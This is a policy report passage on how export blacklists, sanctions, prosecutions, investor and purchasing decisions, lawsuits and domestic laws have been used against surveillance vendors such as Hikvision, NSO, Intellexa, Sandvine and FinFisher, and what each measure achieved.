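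| Tools that extract data from seized phones | Israel, Sweden, the United States and Canada | Loss of the best-known products; Russian and Chinese makers would remain |
| Commercial spyware | Israel and the EU states that host the companies, including Italy, Greece, Cyprus, Spain and Bulgaria | Serious delay and higher prices, if the companies can't move to the Gulf or Asia |
| Chips for reading all of a country's messages or describing all its video | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Higher costs for mass analysis, but little effect on searches for known people |

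## Acting against named companies

A government that can't persuade other supplier countries to adopt its rule can still act against a single company. The United States has done this most often, mainly through the Entity List. European prosecutors have pursued a few exporters, and Italy once withdrew a company's licence. These measures have badly hurt several small spyware makers but have had much less effect on the Chinese companies that make surveillance cameras.

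### What each measure cuts off

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Once a company is listed, anyone in the world needs a licence to send it an item covered by US export rules, even an item such as an office computer that other buyers can get without one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often reviews licence applications with a presumption that it will refuse them, as it did for the Israeli spyware maker NSO, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

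The rules cover American goods, software and know-how anywhere in the world. For most destinations, they also cover a product made abroad if more than a quarter of its value is American content that would need a licence for the buyer's country. Most ordinary parts need no licence for China, so they don't count towards the quarter. A listed Chinese company can therefore often buy a hard drive or a simple chip legally if an American firm makes it in a foreign factory.

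A listing doesn't restrict the company's own sales. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, may still sell to any police force that wants its products. SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026) describes a listing as effectively prohibiting US businesses from dealing with the company. This overstates the law, though many banks and suppliers become nervous enough to stop dealing with the company.

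The three lawmakers in that article wanted the Commerce Department to list three Indian companies that they accuse of hacking Americans for paying clients. They also asked the Treasury to sanction the companies, according to *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026). Treasury sanctions freeze the target's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the target. Foreign banks usually refuse the target's business too, because they could otherwise lose access to dollars.

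| Measure | What it stops | What can continue | Subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Unlicensed supply of items under US rules | The company's sales, and supplies from elsewhere | Separate companies only if BIS names them, as of December 2026 |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Payments and dealings that involve Americans or US banks | Business through banks that don't need dollars | Covered if sanctioned parties own at least 50% |
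| Treasury investment ban | American purchases of the company's shares | Sales, supplies and other investors | Only if the Treasury names them |
| Criminal case | Whatever the court orders, including seizure of profits | Usually everything until then | Prosecutors must charge each person or company |

The US government also weighs diplomacy when it decides which companies to blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listings but the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. The blacklist had not changed since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

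### Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii

In October 2019 the United States listed Hikvision and its rival Dahua, along with the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. It accused them of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslims in China's Xinjiang region. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, the Trump administration had not previously cited human rights as a reason for action in its economic conflict with China.

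Hikvision (2020) reported revenue of 57.66 billion yuan for 2019, of which 16.24 billion came from abroad. In 2025, overseas revenue from its main business was 27.22 billion yuan ($3.81 billion), or 29.42% of total revenue of about 92.5 billion. Overseas sales grew by about two thirds in six years, while their share of revenue hardly changed. Actual growth was probably higher, because the 2025 figure leaves out newer lines such as robots and thermal cameras.

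Hikvision is still growing. Its third-quarter filing, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), shows revenue up 12.6% to 74.04 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Net profit rose 38.6% to 12.91 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2019. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported in July that the company expected annual revenue above 100 billion yuan. Overseas growth was slower, at 5.84% in the first half, which Hikvision blamed on unrest in some regions. Dahua (2026) reported first-half revenue of 16.7 billion yuan, up 10%.

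Hikvision's revenue grew by 15.7% in 2019 and then by an average of about 8% a year until 2025. Chinese local governments also cut their spending in those years, and several Western countries restricted purchases of the company's cameras. The listing therefore explains at most part of the slowdown, and these figures can't show how much.

Hikvision's general manager, Hu Yangzhong, told reporters that the company had spent two years preparing for the listing and had reduced its use of American components, according to Gadgets 360. He also told analysts that Hikvision bought most of its chips from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei's HiSilicon, but still relied heavily on some American optical parts (TechNode, *US sanctions to not have long term impact says Hikvision executives*, 2019). TechCentral reported that Hikvision had stockpiled key parts and that most of its American suppliers kept selling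 to it without special licences.

The trade publication IPVM had predicted much of this before the listing, in *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*. It wrote that network cameras can generally be made without American core components, and contrasted the camera makers with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that almost shut down in 2018 when it lost its American supplies. IPVM expected more harm to the companies' AI products, because their servers used Nvidia graphics cards. But a whole city's face matching can run on gaming cards, so even losing the Nvidia cards would have mattered less for watching crowds than for building the most advanced products.

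The United States has applied a stricter version of the listing to Huawei. In May 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the company's 2019 listing had had some effect but missed its goals, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The department then extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, so many camera makers, listed or not, had to stop buying from HiSilicon. The stricter rule held HiSilicon back for about three years. By 2023 it was shipping new camera chips to manufacturers in China and abroad, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei subsidiary ships advanced surveillance camera chips* (2023).

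Such rules also give Chinese companies a reason to stop buying American products permanently. CSIS reports that the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time for two years to remove American technology from its supply chain.

SenseTime and Megvii were more vulnerable because they were losing money and needed investors. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares on the day the company was due to price its Hong Kong share offering. SenseTime postponed the sale, found other buyers, mostly Chinese, and raised about $740 million later that month. Its revenue then fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, as Chinese cities spent less on surveillance. By 2024 it earned most of its money from generative AI. Megvii had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong two months before the US blacklisted it. It let that application lapse, applied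 in Shanghai instead and withdrew in November 2024. Blacklisting made it harder for both companies to raise money, but SenseTime's move away from surveillance probably owed more to weak demand in China.

### NSO and Intellexa

BIS listed NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, in November 2021. It said they had supplied foreign governments with tools that those governments used against journalists, activists and officials. NSO was much easier to hurt than Hikvision because it owed lenders about $500 million. Within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default. The American defence company L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology in 2022 but gave up after the White House objected. That August NSO cut about 100 jobs and replaced its chief executive.

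A buyout valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019. In October 2025 an American group led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control of it, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. The listing was one of several causes of this fall in value. Israel had also cut the number of countries to which its cyber companies could sell, and WhatsApp had sued NSO for hacking its users. WhatsApp won an injunction in October 2025 as well (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

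NSO has paid Washington lobbyists for years to get it off the list. Its new owners made David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, executive chairman. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, eight months after the sale. Friedman's appointment may do more to get NSO removed than any reform of the company, since the officials who would have to vote for removal work for Trump.

The United States has used both export controls and sanctions against Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware. BIS added four of its companies to the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies, and that September it sanctioned five more people and another company. Korzak notes that the United States has also restricted visas for people involved in the spyware trade.

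Sanctions on individuals put pressure on people who might otherwise start again under a new company name, because lawyers, directors and shareholders need bank accounts wherever they live. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on Hamou and two others, and an official said that each had taken steps to separate from Intellexa. If that is true, the sanctions worked on those three people. But the Treasury published little evidence of it and kept its sanctions on Dilian.

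Predator also survived the first sanctions. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future saw fewer of its servers afterwards, then found new ones within months. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two other people over the use of Predator to spy on Greek politicians and journalists. They remained free while they appealed. The case was possible because Greek investigators could reach the victims' phones and the company's offices and staff. Prosecutors can seldom do this when the victims live in another country.

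### Sandvine's promise

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sells deep packet inspection equipment to phone companies. Governments can also use it to block websites or redirect a target's browser towards spyware. BIS listed Sandvine in February 2024 for supplying Egypt, where the authorities had used its products to censor the web and target politicians and activists.

Eight months later BIS took Sandvine off the list. The company had promised to leave 56 countries that it considered undemocratic. It had left 32, was preparing to leave the other 24, and said it would be out of Egypt by the end of March 2025. It also promised to put human rights experts in its leadership and to give 1% of its profits to groups that defend internet freedom.

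Sandvine is the clearest case of a listing that changed a company's conduct, and it had more to lose than most. An American private equity firm owned it, its equipment ran on American processors, and most of its customers were ordinary phone companies that could buy from a competitor with a better reputation. Repressive governments were a smaller part of its business, so it could stop selling to them and still survive.

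Sandvine later restructured its debts under the supervision of a Canadian court, its lenders took over, and in 2025 it changed its name to AppLogic Networks. There is no public audit of its withdrawals, so outsiders can't confirm that it has left all 56 countries or that local partners have stopped maintaining its equipment there.

It is also uncertain what the governments did next, but Pakistan's experience is a warning. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan had built its national web filter with Sandvine equipment in 2018 and switched to a Chinese supplier, Geedge Networks, in 2023. The switch predates the American listing, but it shows that a Chinese company can replace Sandvine in a national system within a few years. The listing certainly kept a North American company out of further abuse, but it may only have delayed some of Sandvine's former customers.

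### Prosecutions and a lost licence

A prosecutor must prove that particular people broke a particular law, which takes much longer than adding a name to a list. The German case against FinFisher, a Munich company, began with a fake website that in 2017 offered Turkish opposition marchers an Android app containing the company's spyware. Four German organisations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. They argued that the program's files dated from 2016, when exporters already needed a licence for such software, and that the German government had said it had issued none.

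Investigators searched 15 offices and homes in Germany and Romania in October 2020. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting surveillance software without a licence. They alleged the managers sold it to Turkey's intelligence service for €5.04 million and routed the deal on paper through a company in Bulgaria. The contract dated from January 2015, more than eight years before the charges, and no verdict is publicly known.

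FinFisher had closed by then. Prosecutors had seized its bank accounts to recover the profits of the alleged illegal sales, and the company filed for insolvency in early 2022. The seizure closed the company within months, which a trial might not have done in a decade. Prosecutors could seize the accounts because the export needed a licence and FinFisher apparently had none. A company that sold face recognition software to the same agency would probably have broken no law.

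The French case over Amesys concerns complicity in torture, so it does not depend on whether the company had an export licence. Amesys sold Gaddafi's Libya an internet monitoring system, and two human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011. Libyans testified that interrogators had confronted them with their own emails while torturing them. Former managers of Amesys later ran Nexa Technologies, which sold a similar system to Egypt.

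In 2021 judges in Paris placed four executives under formal investigation for complicity in acts of torture, a step French judges take before deciding whether to order a trial. Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that the cases were ongoing and that the executives denied the charges. Fifteen years after the complaint, the cases have not led to a judgment from which other exporters could learn how much they must know about a buyer to share responsibility for what it does.

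Italy acted much faster against Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. Leaked emails had exposed its customers in 2015, and early in 2016 the Italian student Giulio Regeni was tortured and murdered in Egypt, one of the countries Hacking Team sold to. That spring the economy ministry withdrew the general licence that had let the company sell to dozens of countries. The company then needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU.

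The decision didn't require a court or proof that Egyptian officers had used the software on Regeni. Hacking Team lost business but kept going with help from a new investor whom journalists linked to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 another company bought it and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security firm Kaspersky traced a spying campaign to Memento's software, and the company's head confirmed that the program was Memento's.

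### New names, subsidiaries and resellers

Changing a company's name is cheap, and spyware makers do it often. Candiru registered itself under at least four other names between 2017 and 2020. Appin, one of the Indian hacking companies in the lawmakers' letter, is now called Sunkissed Organic Farms, according to SC Media. A listed company is still restricted under a new name, but a supplier that screens customers by searching a database for their names may miss the match, so BIS adds known aliases and addresses to its entries.

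A company can evade trade restrictions by moving its business into another company that they don't name. Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. The Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) traced links among 435 people, companies and other bodies in the spyware market across 42 countries. In 2025 the American investment firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru's business and, according to the Israeli press, moved its staff and assets into a new company that was not on the US Entity List.

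A listing normally covers the company it names and its branches, but not legally separate subsidiaries, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. An exporter still needs a licence if it knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to the listed parent. To restrict Hikvision's subsidiaries in Xinjiang, the United States had to name them separately, years after it listed the parent. JW Insights mentions one of them, Yutian Haishi Meitian Electronic Technology.

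In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule adds listed companies' holdings together, so if Hikvision owned 30% of a joint venture and Dahua owned 25%, the venture would be covered. Selling six percentage points to a friendly investor would bring it below the threshold. The Treasury already used a similar test for its sanctions, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*.

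The rule lasted about six weeks before the United States suspended it in November 2025, in exchange for China's suspension of new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, an American supplier can therefore legally sell to an unlisted Hikvision subsidiary if the supplier has no reason to think the goods will go to the parent company.

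Resellers can also buy goods for a listed company and ship them on, and a government has to find these resellers before it can list them. In November 2026 the United States restricted shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies amid suspicions that AI chips were reaching China, and International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reported that lawmakers were asking why it had taken so long. Expensive AI chips are already hard to trace, and the cheap parts that police need for face matching are harder because they pass through thousands of distributors.

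Resellers also put their own names on a listed company's products. BloombergQuint's *Huawei Is Blocked in U.S., But Its Chips Power Cameras Everywhere* reported that Dahua and Hikvision made cameras that other firms sold under their own brands, and that Honeywell, a major American government supplier, used Dahua's designs. The Entity List allows this because it restricts only what a listed company receives. A buyer trying to avoid Dahua on principle may therefore still end up with its cameras.

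### What a camera maker has to lose

NSO and Sandvine depended on outside money, and Sandvine also needed customers who cared about its reputation. FinFisher had its bank accounts in the country whose law it had allegedly broken. A large Chinese maker of cheap cameras has few of these weaknesses.

Hikvision can replace most of its American parts and legally buy many of the rest from foreign factories. Investors also have little leverage over it. In June 2021 the United States barred Americans from investing in Hikvision and other companies. But Yicai reports that Hikvision has not sold new shares since its stock market debut in 2010, when it raised 3.4 billion yuan, and has since paid out more than 75 billion in dividends. The Chinese state buys its cameras. Hikvision's third-quarter filing also lists three shareholders belonging to the state's defence electronics group, which together own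 about 42% of the company.

Hikvision's reputation matters more abroad, where the company sells to shops, offices and city governments as well as police. It warned in 2019 that it might lose foreign customers because of the listing, and some did leave. Other customers replaced them, and an interior ministry that wants to identify protesters has no reason to object to cameras that police used in Xinjiang.

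Hikvision's greatest remaining weakness is its dependence on banks. It has to collect more than 27 billion yuan a year from foreign customers, and many of their banks would refuse to handle the payments if the US Treasury cut Hikvision off from the dollar system. *US Tech Sanctions on China*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, cites reports in May 2022 that the United States planned to do this, and notes that very few companies of Hikvision's size are on the Treasury's list. The United States did not carry out the plan. Blocking sanctions would have left shops, hospitals and city governments around the world, many of them in allied countries, unable to pay for cameras or get them repaired, and China would probably have retaliated.

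A small face recognition vendor in an allied country is a more promising target. It may depend on Western investors, American cloud services and a few large contracts, as NSO and Sandvine did, so the threat of a listing alone could make it stop selling to an abusive police force. The same threat would mean little to Papillon, whose software Georgia uses, because a Russian company that supplies its own government's police has already lost most of its Western suppliers and investors.

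## Using tools other than export controls

A company that sells face search software to foreign police usually needs no export licence, but it needs funding, customers and laws in the importing country that allow the purchase. Governments, investors and courts can restrict these. Most of their tools bind only companies in rich democracies. Laws in the importing country can also block Chinese or Russian systems, but only if regulators and courts there can enforce them against the police.

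### Checks that vendors make themselves

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every company should carry out human rights due diligence, its own process for finding and preventing harm that its sales may cause. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has similar guidelines. SIPRI points out that both clearly apply to products outside export controls, so they cover face search software that no licensing authority reviews.

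Neither set of standards is binding, but governments that follow the OECD guidelines run offices that hear complaints. In 2013 Privacy International and several other groups complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied FinFisher spyware to Bahrain, where the authorities used it against activists. The office reported in early 2015, after FinFisher's makers had signed their Turkish contract that January. It could not establish that Gamma had made the sale, but it found that the company had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence and recommended that it adopt both. The office could not impose a penalty.

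The US State Department published guidance for sellers of surveillance products, as a draft in 2019 and in final form in September 2020. It advises sellers to study what the product can do, the buyer's record and the surveillance laws in the buyer's country. It then advises them to write limits into the contract, such as a right to end support after abuse, and to drop the deal if the risk remains too high. The guidance is voluntary, and companies do not have to show their findings to anyone.

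NSO adopted a human rights policy in 2019 that it said followed the UN principles. In June 2021 it reported that it had turned down more than $300 million of business after human rights reviews. The revelations about Pegasus came a few weeks later. NSO may well have refused some buyers who were worse than those it accepted, but outsiders could not check because the company did not name its customers.

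### The EU's due diligence directive

In 2024 the EU made some of these standards binding on large companies. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires them to identify and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains.

Weapons makers had argued that their main duty is to apply for a licence, and that the state granting it is responsible for assessing the human rights risk. Lawmakers partly accepted this. According to SIPRI, the directive excludes the distribution, transport and storage of a product under export control once an authority has approved the export. Human Rights Watch wants the European Commission to clarify how the directive relates to the licensing guidelines, and what responsibilities a state has if it grants a licence despite red flags.

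Removing that exclusion would do little about police use of facial recognition, since most facial recognition technology is not under export control. In the later stages of the supply chain, the directive's duties cover only partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company. A police force that uses the product to search for marchers does none of these things, so the directive could require a vendor to look into its reseller but not into the police force that bought from the reseller.

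The EU then narrowed the directive before it had applied to anyone. Legal Theory Blog's *Strampelli on the Omnibus I Directive and the EU Sustainable Finance Trilemma* (2026) identifies the amending law as Directive 2026/470, and ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn't Going Away* (2026) dates its publication to 26 February 2026. The due diligence duties will start in July 2029 and apply only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies that earn that much in the EU. The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule that would have helped victims sue.

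Few surveillance vendors are that large. The French group IDEMIA might be, but most face recognition companies and all the known spyware makers are much smaller. Hikvision's sales outside China were about $3.8 billion in 2025, so the directive would cover the company only if nearly half of those sales were in the EU.

*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, blames the changes on closed-door consultations that gave too much weight to large companies and American interests. The same could happen in the Commission's evaluation of the dual-use regulation.

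### Refusals to sell

A company can refuse a sale faster than a government can ban it. In April 2019, Microsoft's Brad Smith described two sales the company had refused. A Californian police agency had wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras, but Microsoft thought the software would wrongly flag too many women and people from minorities. The company had also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House rates as not free. Smith did not name the country, so outsiders cannot check whether it bought a system from another supplier.

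In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Specialist vendors continued to supply the police. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a system that helps British police and immigration officials match fingerprints and photographs. IBM told critics that the system could not process video and had nothing to do with mass surveillance. The contract is consistent with the wording of IBM's 2020 pledge, but many people who welcomed the pledge had probably understood it more broadly.

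Police contracts were a tiny part of business for Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, so the companies could drop them without losing much revenue. A company that sells mainly to interior ministries would lose most of its revenue if it did the same, so the companies most likely to refuse are the ones that abusive police forces need least.

### Investors

In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company. NBC News then reported that a secret surveillance project in the West Bank used AnyVision's software. A law firm that Microsoft hired to investigate found that the Israeli authorities used the software at border checkpoints but that it did not power a mass surveillance programme. Microsoft sold its stake in March 2020 anyway. It also stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, saying that a small shareholder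 has too little control over how customers use sensitive technology.

In July 2021 AnyVision, which later renamed itself Oosto, raised $235 million from other investors, more than three times what it had raised in the round Microsoft joined. Microsoft's exit clearly did not leave the company short of money, though it may have harmed its reputation.

Public funds can also exclude companies from their investments and publish their reasons. In December 2022 Norway's central bank, which manages the state's oil fund, excluded the Israeli company Cognyte because of the risk that its interception tools contributed to human rights violations. Cognyte's sales have grown since then. An investor's decision hurts a company most when the company is about to raise money and other investors share the concern, as happened to SenseTime in 2021.

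### Public purchasing

From August 2019, Congress barred US federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras, and a year later it extended the ban to contractors that use them. In November 2022, the British government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturers were subject to China's security laws. Australia began removing more than 900 Chinese-made devices from government buildings in 2023.

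These governments were worried about Chinese spying on their own buildings. The bans took some customers away from the camera makers but did not restrict what the companies could sell to police elsewhere, and Hikvision's overseas sales kept growing.

A government could instead refuse to buy from any company that supplies abusive police. The United States tried something similar with spyware in March 2023, when President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. Vendors of such spyware risked losing a very rich customer.

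A weakness of the 2023 executive order limiting federal use of commercial spyware is that each administration decides how strictly to apply it. In September 2024, the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker, and the Biden administration paused it for review. In January 2025, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025.

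### Conditions on loans

"Safe city" projects, which link a city's cameras to a police control room, cost far more than recognition software, and poorer governments often borrow to pay for them. In 2019 Ugandan police bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei, reportedly with a loan from the London-based bank Standard Chartered. When the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate, set off protests in November 2020, police arrested more than 800 people and acknowledged using the cameras and facial recognition to find suspects.

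A lender could have paid for the cameras but not the face matching, or released the money in stages as an independent regulator checked the search logs. Its influence would have ended with the last payment. Western lenders sometimes use this power. In August 2023 the World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda because of a harsh law against gay people. It resumed lending in June 2025 after adding safeguards to its projects, although the law remained in force.

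Loan conditions also work only if the borrower prefers that loan to one without conditions. In January 2021 a US government development bank offered Ecuador up to $3.5 billion, partly to pay off Chinese debts, and Ecuador agreed to keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks. The next Ecuadorian government renegotiated its debts with the Chinese banks instead. The agreement also did not cover the Chinese-built ECU-911 camera network.

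### Lawsuits by victims

In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the American company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had worked in California to design parts of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system, and that Chinese police had used the system to find, arrest and torture them. Lawyers for one plaintiff said that police had confronted him with his own emails and a website he had created anonymously while they tortured him.

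The case ended 15 years later without a trial, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Cisco in June 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Supreme Court dismisses Falun Gong lawsuit*). The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the court had suggested that judges might recognise a few new kinds of claim under it, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett now called that class of claims "a null set" (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). The court did not decide whether Cisco had helped the police.

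David Scheffer, a former US war crimes ambassador who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that American companies can now help repressive governments without fear of such suits. The practical change is smaller than that suggests, because by Scheffer's count only 52 of the 300 suits filed under the statute by 2022 had succeeded. But even a small chance of having to open its files to a court can make a company's lawyers cautious, and the ruling has almost eliminated that chance.

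Spyware victims can also sue, because breaking into a phone may violate American hacking law. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in November 2022 over at least 226 infections with its Pegasus spyware. A judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. The journalists' lawyers said they would appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*). Victims in Europe also face years of litigation, because governments invoke national security to keep their surveillance secret (Paganini 2026, *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*). People whom police recognise on street cameras are in a weaker position than either group, because nobody hacked their phones.

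### WhatsApp against NSO

Technology platforms have more money than victims and can sue over their own losses. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that NSO studied WhatsApp's code, built a modified version of the app and used it to send spyware through WhatsApp's servers. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and California hacking laws and for breach of contract.

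That left the jury to decide only the damages. In May 2025 it awarded WhatsApp the $444,719 in compensation it had asked for, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation because she did not have a sufficient basis to call NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious", Courthouse News reported. This reduced them to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025), and brought the total judgment to $4,447,190.

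The formula ties the punishment to WhatsApp's losses from the attack, which are a poor measure of the harm Pegasus does to its targets. Hamilton had also excluded evidence about who the targets were, so the jury did not consider whether they were journalists or activists. This helped WhatsApp win because it never had to prove repression, but it also made the case a dispute about servers.

The injunction mattered more than the damages. It forbids NSO to open WhatsApp accounts or to develop, use or sell technology that interacts with the service, and orders it to delete the code it had built to do so. Hamilton accepted that secretly reading users' messages harms WhatsApp itself, because the company sells privacy. NSO's head of research had testified that getting round WhatsApp's security "is our business", and NSO argued that the injunction would force it to close. In December 2025 Hamilton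 refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that NSO is contesting the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages.

Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links. Its evidence was a statement by one investigator, who had matched the accounts to patterns that WhatsApp associates with NSO's testing but did not explain how. Hamilton refused on 16 October. She ruled that WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid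 against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

WhatsApp had kept its methods secret because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said that requiring companies to disclose such methods would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar risk. But a court can't punish a company on the word of its opponent's employee, so WhatsApp may need to let an independent expert examine the evidence in confidence.

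NSO's customers have not stopped using Pegasus. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concluded with high confidence that the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. The injunction protects WhatsApp's service, but it doesn't protect people whom operators reach another way.

A platform has no comparable claim against most face recognition vendors, whose software works on the police's own cameras and photographs. The exceptions are companies that copy pictures from social networks, such as Clearview AI. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by civil liberties groups under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, but it can still sell to police.

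### Laws and courts in the importing country

An importing state can forbid its police to use a system, regardless of who made it. Serbia came close to doing this after its interior ministry announced in 2019 that Huawei would supply Belgrade with a network of facial recognition cameras. Serbia's data protection law, modelled on the EU's, required the ministry to assess the risks first, and the data protection commissioner rejected the assessment that November. The government twice drafted police laws that would have permitted the technology, but withdrew them in 2021 and 2022 after public opposition.

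Serbia installed the cameras, but by the end of 2022 its interior ministry still had no clear legal basis for using them to match faces. No export control has restricted a Chinese supplier's project as much. However, outsiders cannot easily confirm that police never turned on face matching, and the use of Cellebrite's tools against Serbian activists shows that one legal victory does little to protect people from other kinds of surveillance.

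Courts can intervene later, when there is evidence of how police have used the system. Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. Investigators found that the city had made millions of requests to the national identity registry, although the list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. The people it looked up included politicians, journalists and activists. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and that September a court ruled that the city had acted unconstitutionally by starting it without the oversight the law required.

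In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a detained activist. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had already left the court's system, so the ruling changed nothing there. Georgia accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1999, and people fined over the Rustaveli protests can make the same argument to the court once Georgian courts have rejected it. A ruling would probably take years, but the fines are due now.

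A moratorium gives lawmakers time to write rules. Morocco's data protection commission suspended facial recognition in public and private places from 2019 until the end of 2020. The suspension delayed facial recognition cameras in the capital, Rabat, but did not settle whether it should have them, and Rabat later planned a network of 4,000.

Data protection law is much weaker against a foreign vendor than against a local buyer. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total for collecting Europeans' faces, but the company has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. Sweden's regulator instead fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

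Accountability often has to wait for a change of government, because a ruling party that uses facial recognition against its opponents has little reason to let prosecutors investigate. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in their inquiry into the use of Pegasus. The surveillance took place under the previous government, which lost power in 2023.

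### The export gap in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police in the EU from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing an attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The act also bans software that builds face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and systems that use biometric data to guess a person's race or political opinions.

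These bans cover systems that companies sell or police use inside the EU. A French company can therefore build and sell to police in Central Asia a crowd scanner that French police may not use on a march. Only Article 5 of the dual-use regulation might restrict the sale, and its reach is uncertain. In 2020, Amnesty International reported one such sale, a contract that Morpho, now part of IDEMIA, won in 2015 to supply facial recognition to the police in Shanghai.

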